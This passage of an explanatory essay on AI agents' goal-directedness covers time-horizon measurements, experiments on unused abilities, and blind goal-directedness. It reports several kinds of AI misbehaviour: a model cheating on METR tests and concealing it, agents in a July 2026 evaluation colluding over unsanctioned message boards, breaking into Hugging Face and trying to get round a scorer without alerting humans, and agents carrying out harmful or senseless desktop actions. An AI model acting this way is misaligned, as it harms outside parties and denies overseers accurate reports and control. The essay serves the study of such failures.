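A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours. Agents usually finish them several times faster, partly because they take fewer actions, so the figure isn't evidence that an agent can stay on course for 16 hours. Agents also do worse on messier work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and precisely specified and can be scored by a program.

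Agents still fail half of their attempts at tasks as long as their 50% horizon. If an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take people up to about 14 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Failures don't seem to occur at a constant rate. METR looked at tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In six attempts at each task, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a fair coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Many of GPT-5's failures therefore had a consistent cause, such as a step it couldn't do, and steadiness alone would not have prevented them.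 A longer horizon may reflect new abilities as much as better use of old ones.

### Abilities that agents leave unused

Everitt and colleagues try to separate an agent's goal-directedness from its ability by scoring its result against the best its abilities allow. The hard part is working out that best result.

In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a measurement is typically off by 10% of the block's height. The model can measure the blocks any number of times. Averaging 16 measurements of a 10 cm block would reduce the typical error from 1 cm to 0.25 cm.

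Everitt and colleagues first had each model estimate one block's height as a separate task, and recorded its errors. Then, in 10,000 simulations, they added errors of this size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that appeared tallest. The average height of these towers shows what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully for the tower as it did for a single block.

Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. The extra text in the larger task didn't explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and got one reading of 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued the task without taking them.

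In a harder task, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and build them, while the software replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and added irrelevant Wikipedia passages to a fifth of its messages. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made nearly full use of their abilities. GPT-4o could build a requested pair of towers almost without error when that was its only job, but it did no better than the other models on the whole task.

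The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar when a tower collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that how fully a model uses its abilities is a fairly stable trait. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", but they still fell well short of what its measuring skill allowed.

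The score counts only progress towards the goal in the prompt, so a low score may mean that a model has stopped pursuing that goal or that it is also pursuing another one. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 20 times.

The tests ran in March and April 2025 and excluded models that reason at length, because those models often made up the results of their actions. The experiment shows how to separate an agent's ability from its use of that ability, but it is weak evidence about current agents.

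### Right moves on the wrong map

An agent may also go wrong because it misperceives its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues looked for such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B, the model that navigated to a goal square on a grid. They trained small networks called probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probes were correct about 70% of the time. They usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but were poor at locating walls.

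Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the map the probes recovered. On average, 58% of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. Many of its errors therefore seem to come from pursuing the goal with a poor map, much like those of Shakey the robot.

The 58% figure is probably too high, because some wrong moves will match a wrong map by chance. This is more likely on open grids, where two of the four directions are often equally good. The share was 88% on grids with few walls and 37% in mazes. Arghal and colleagues couldn't change the agent's moves by altering its internal activity at a single layer, so it isn't clear that the agent uses the recovered map to choose its moves.

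Reasoning seemed to narrow what the model represented. After the model had reasoned, a probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, up from 42%, but the accuracy of the recovered map fell from 75% to 60%. This narrowing may have done little harm here, since the agent could see the whole grid, but it might do more harm to an agent that had to remember an instruction from hours earlier.

The useless key that drew the agent off course on other grids also affected its choice between equally short routes. When the key lay on one of two such routes, the agent picked it up in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

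### Persistence without judgement

An agent can also keep pursuing a goal when it should stop. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, call this blind goal-directedness, a bias towards pursuing a goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. They gave nine models control of a simulated desktop computer and set them 90 tasks, 30 for each of three patterns of this bias.

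One pattern is failing to consider context. For example, a user asks the agent to post the contents of a file as a comment, and the file contains a death threat. Another is guessing when a request is ambiguous. When asked to run a script that tidies a folder, agents often chose between two scripts by name without reading them, and deleted every file. The last pattern is pursuing contradictory or impossible goals, such as turning off a firewall to improve security.

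A language model judged that the agents, on average, intended such an action in 80.8% of tasks and carried it out in 41.3%.

| Model | Showed the intention | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |

Llama-3.2-11B set out to do something harmful or senseless more often than GPT-5 did, but succeeded only about a fifth of the time. It would therefore seem the safest of the nine models if they were judged only by what they carried out. Qwen2.5-7B, the other small model, was similar. Both would do more damage if they became more skilled and changed in no other way.

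Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, so the 80.8% does not estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The judge agreed with human reviewers in about 94% of cases, but the researchers checked this only on runs by GPT-4.1. The agents also had at most 15 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about persistence over long tasks.

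Some agents recognized a problem with their task and carried on. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk was unrealistic, then tried to create it because the user had asked for it. o4-mini, which had been warned to consider safety, wrote that a file permission was insecure and named a safer one, but applied the insecure one anyway. Loosemore and Pinker argued that a capable machine wouldn't badly misunderstand a simple request. These two agents understood their requests and the problems with them, but still went ahead.

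When Shayegani and colleagues told the agents to pause and reflect before each step, the rate of such intentions fell from 63% to 21% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84% to 44% for GPT-4.1. Both models were evidently capable of better judgement than they showed without that instruction.

### Solving the task or passing the test

An agent may also pursue the score instead of the task. METR (2026) reports in a June note that it detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids.

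The estimate of the model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats the cheating. The estimate is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if attempts that involved cheating are left out. METR regards none of these figures as robust.

The lowest and highest figures measure competence at different objectives, namely solving the task within the rules and getting it marked as solved. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how an observer words a goal applies here, because that wording changes the measured competence more than twentyfold. The difference is still informative, because a model that cheats when it could have solved the task honestly is behaving as if the score mattered more than the rules. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect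 how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't reflect the model's inclinations alone.

According to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol also concealed misbehaviour. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported such behaviour, since this suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour in tests would then be weaker evidence that a model keeps to its goals. OpenAI had to approve METR's note before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

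### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed over a thousand records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The agents' task was to exploit a particular flaw in a program and obtain a secret code, but OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible versions.

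OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Most seem to have been trying to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking access to the scoring program or information about it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

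The agents pursued this aim persistently but acted on a false belief. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the secret codes without solving their tasks. They didn't use it, because they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject a code obtained that way, and they spent days trying to get around this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have submitted the codes at once for a perfect score. Like KataGo, they seem to have kept their objective while misjudging their situation.

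The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. Some questioned whether it was ethical, and one decided not to take part. Another asked the group whether it should email a stranger to request access to some data, and dropped the idea when a different agent objected. But these concerns very rarely limited what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

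Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it. This doesn't necessarily show that they kept to their goals, because they were reading one another's messages, and some joined a team with little thought about whether it would help their own task. Rajcic and Søgaard note that measures of goal-directedness usually treat an agent as if it acted alone. In their example, two mice compete for the same cheese, and when one walks away, the other can't tell whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Similarly, an agent that joins an attack alongside hundreds of others may be pursuing its own goal or copying them.

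The evidence also comes from a selected group, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and Wijk and colleagues studied only those that found the message board. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that most of the activity came from an internal model that the investigators call "highly persistent", and only about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. A less persistent model might have given up on an impossible task.

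The attack was not an isolated case, however. The Decoder reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of leading companies' agents going against what users wanted, escaping from test environments or fabricating results. We can't calculate a rate from that number without knowing how many tasks agents completed without incident.

### Did the agents' goals drift?

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a task. It differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a different goal during training. Many of the July agents ran for several days, so they had plenty of time to drift.

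The agents' activities moved far from the assignment. They began by trying to exploit a flaw in a program, then looked for ways to cheat, studied the scorer, attacked an outside company and worked on one another's problems. But this doesn't necessarily mean their goal changed. Someone who sets out to bake a cake may end up repairing the car because it is the only way to reach the shop, and still want the cake.

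One test is whether an agent abandons an activity that no longer serves its original goal. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating research sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's computers and the programs in the agents' tasks. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This suggests that it was still treating the attack as a way to get a passing score.

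Other agents' behavior is harder to explain as an attempt to get a passing score for themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own attempt but would give the other agents useful information. One of them had a large budget left but judged that its chance of success might already be close to zero, in which case it was giving up very little. But Wijk and colleagues report that many agents made substantial sacrifices, and one reasoned that it should obey the collective. Wanting to pass doesn't explain that agent's choice, though wanting as many agents as possible to pass might.

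These agents drifted if they acquired the wider goal while they were working, but they may have started with it. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Helping other agents may sometimes have led to higher scores in training, which could have taught them to do it before the July evaluation began.
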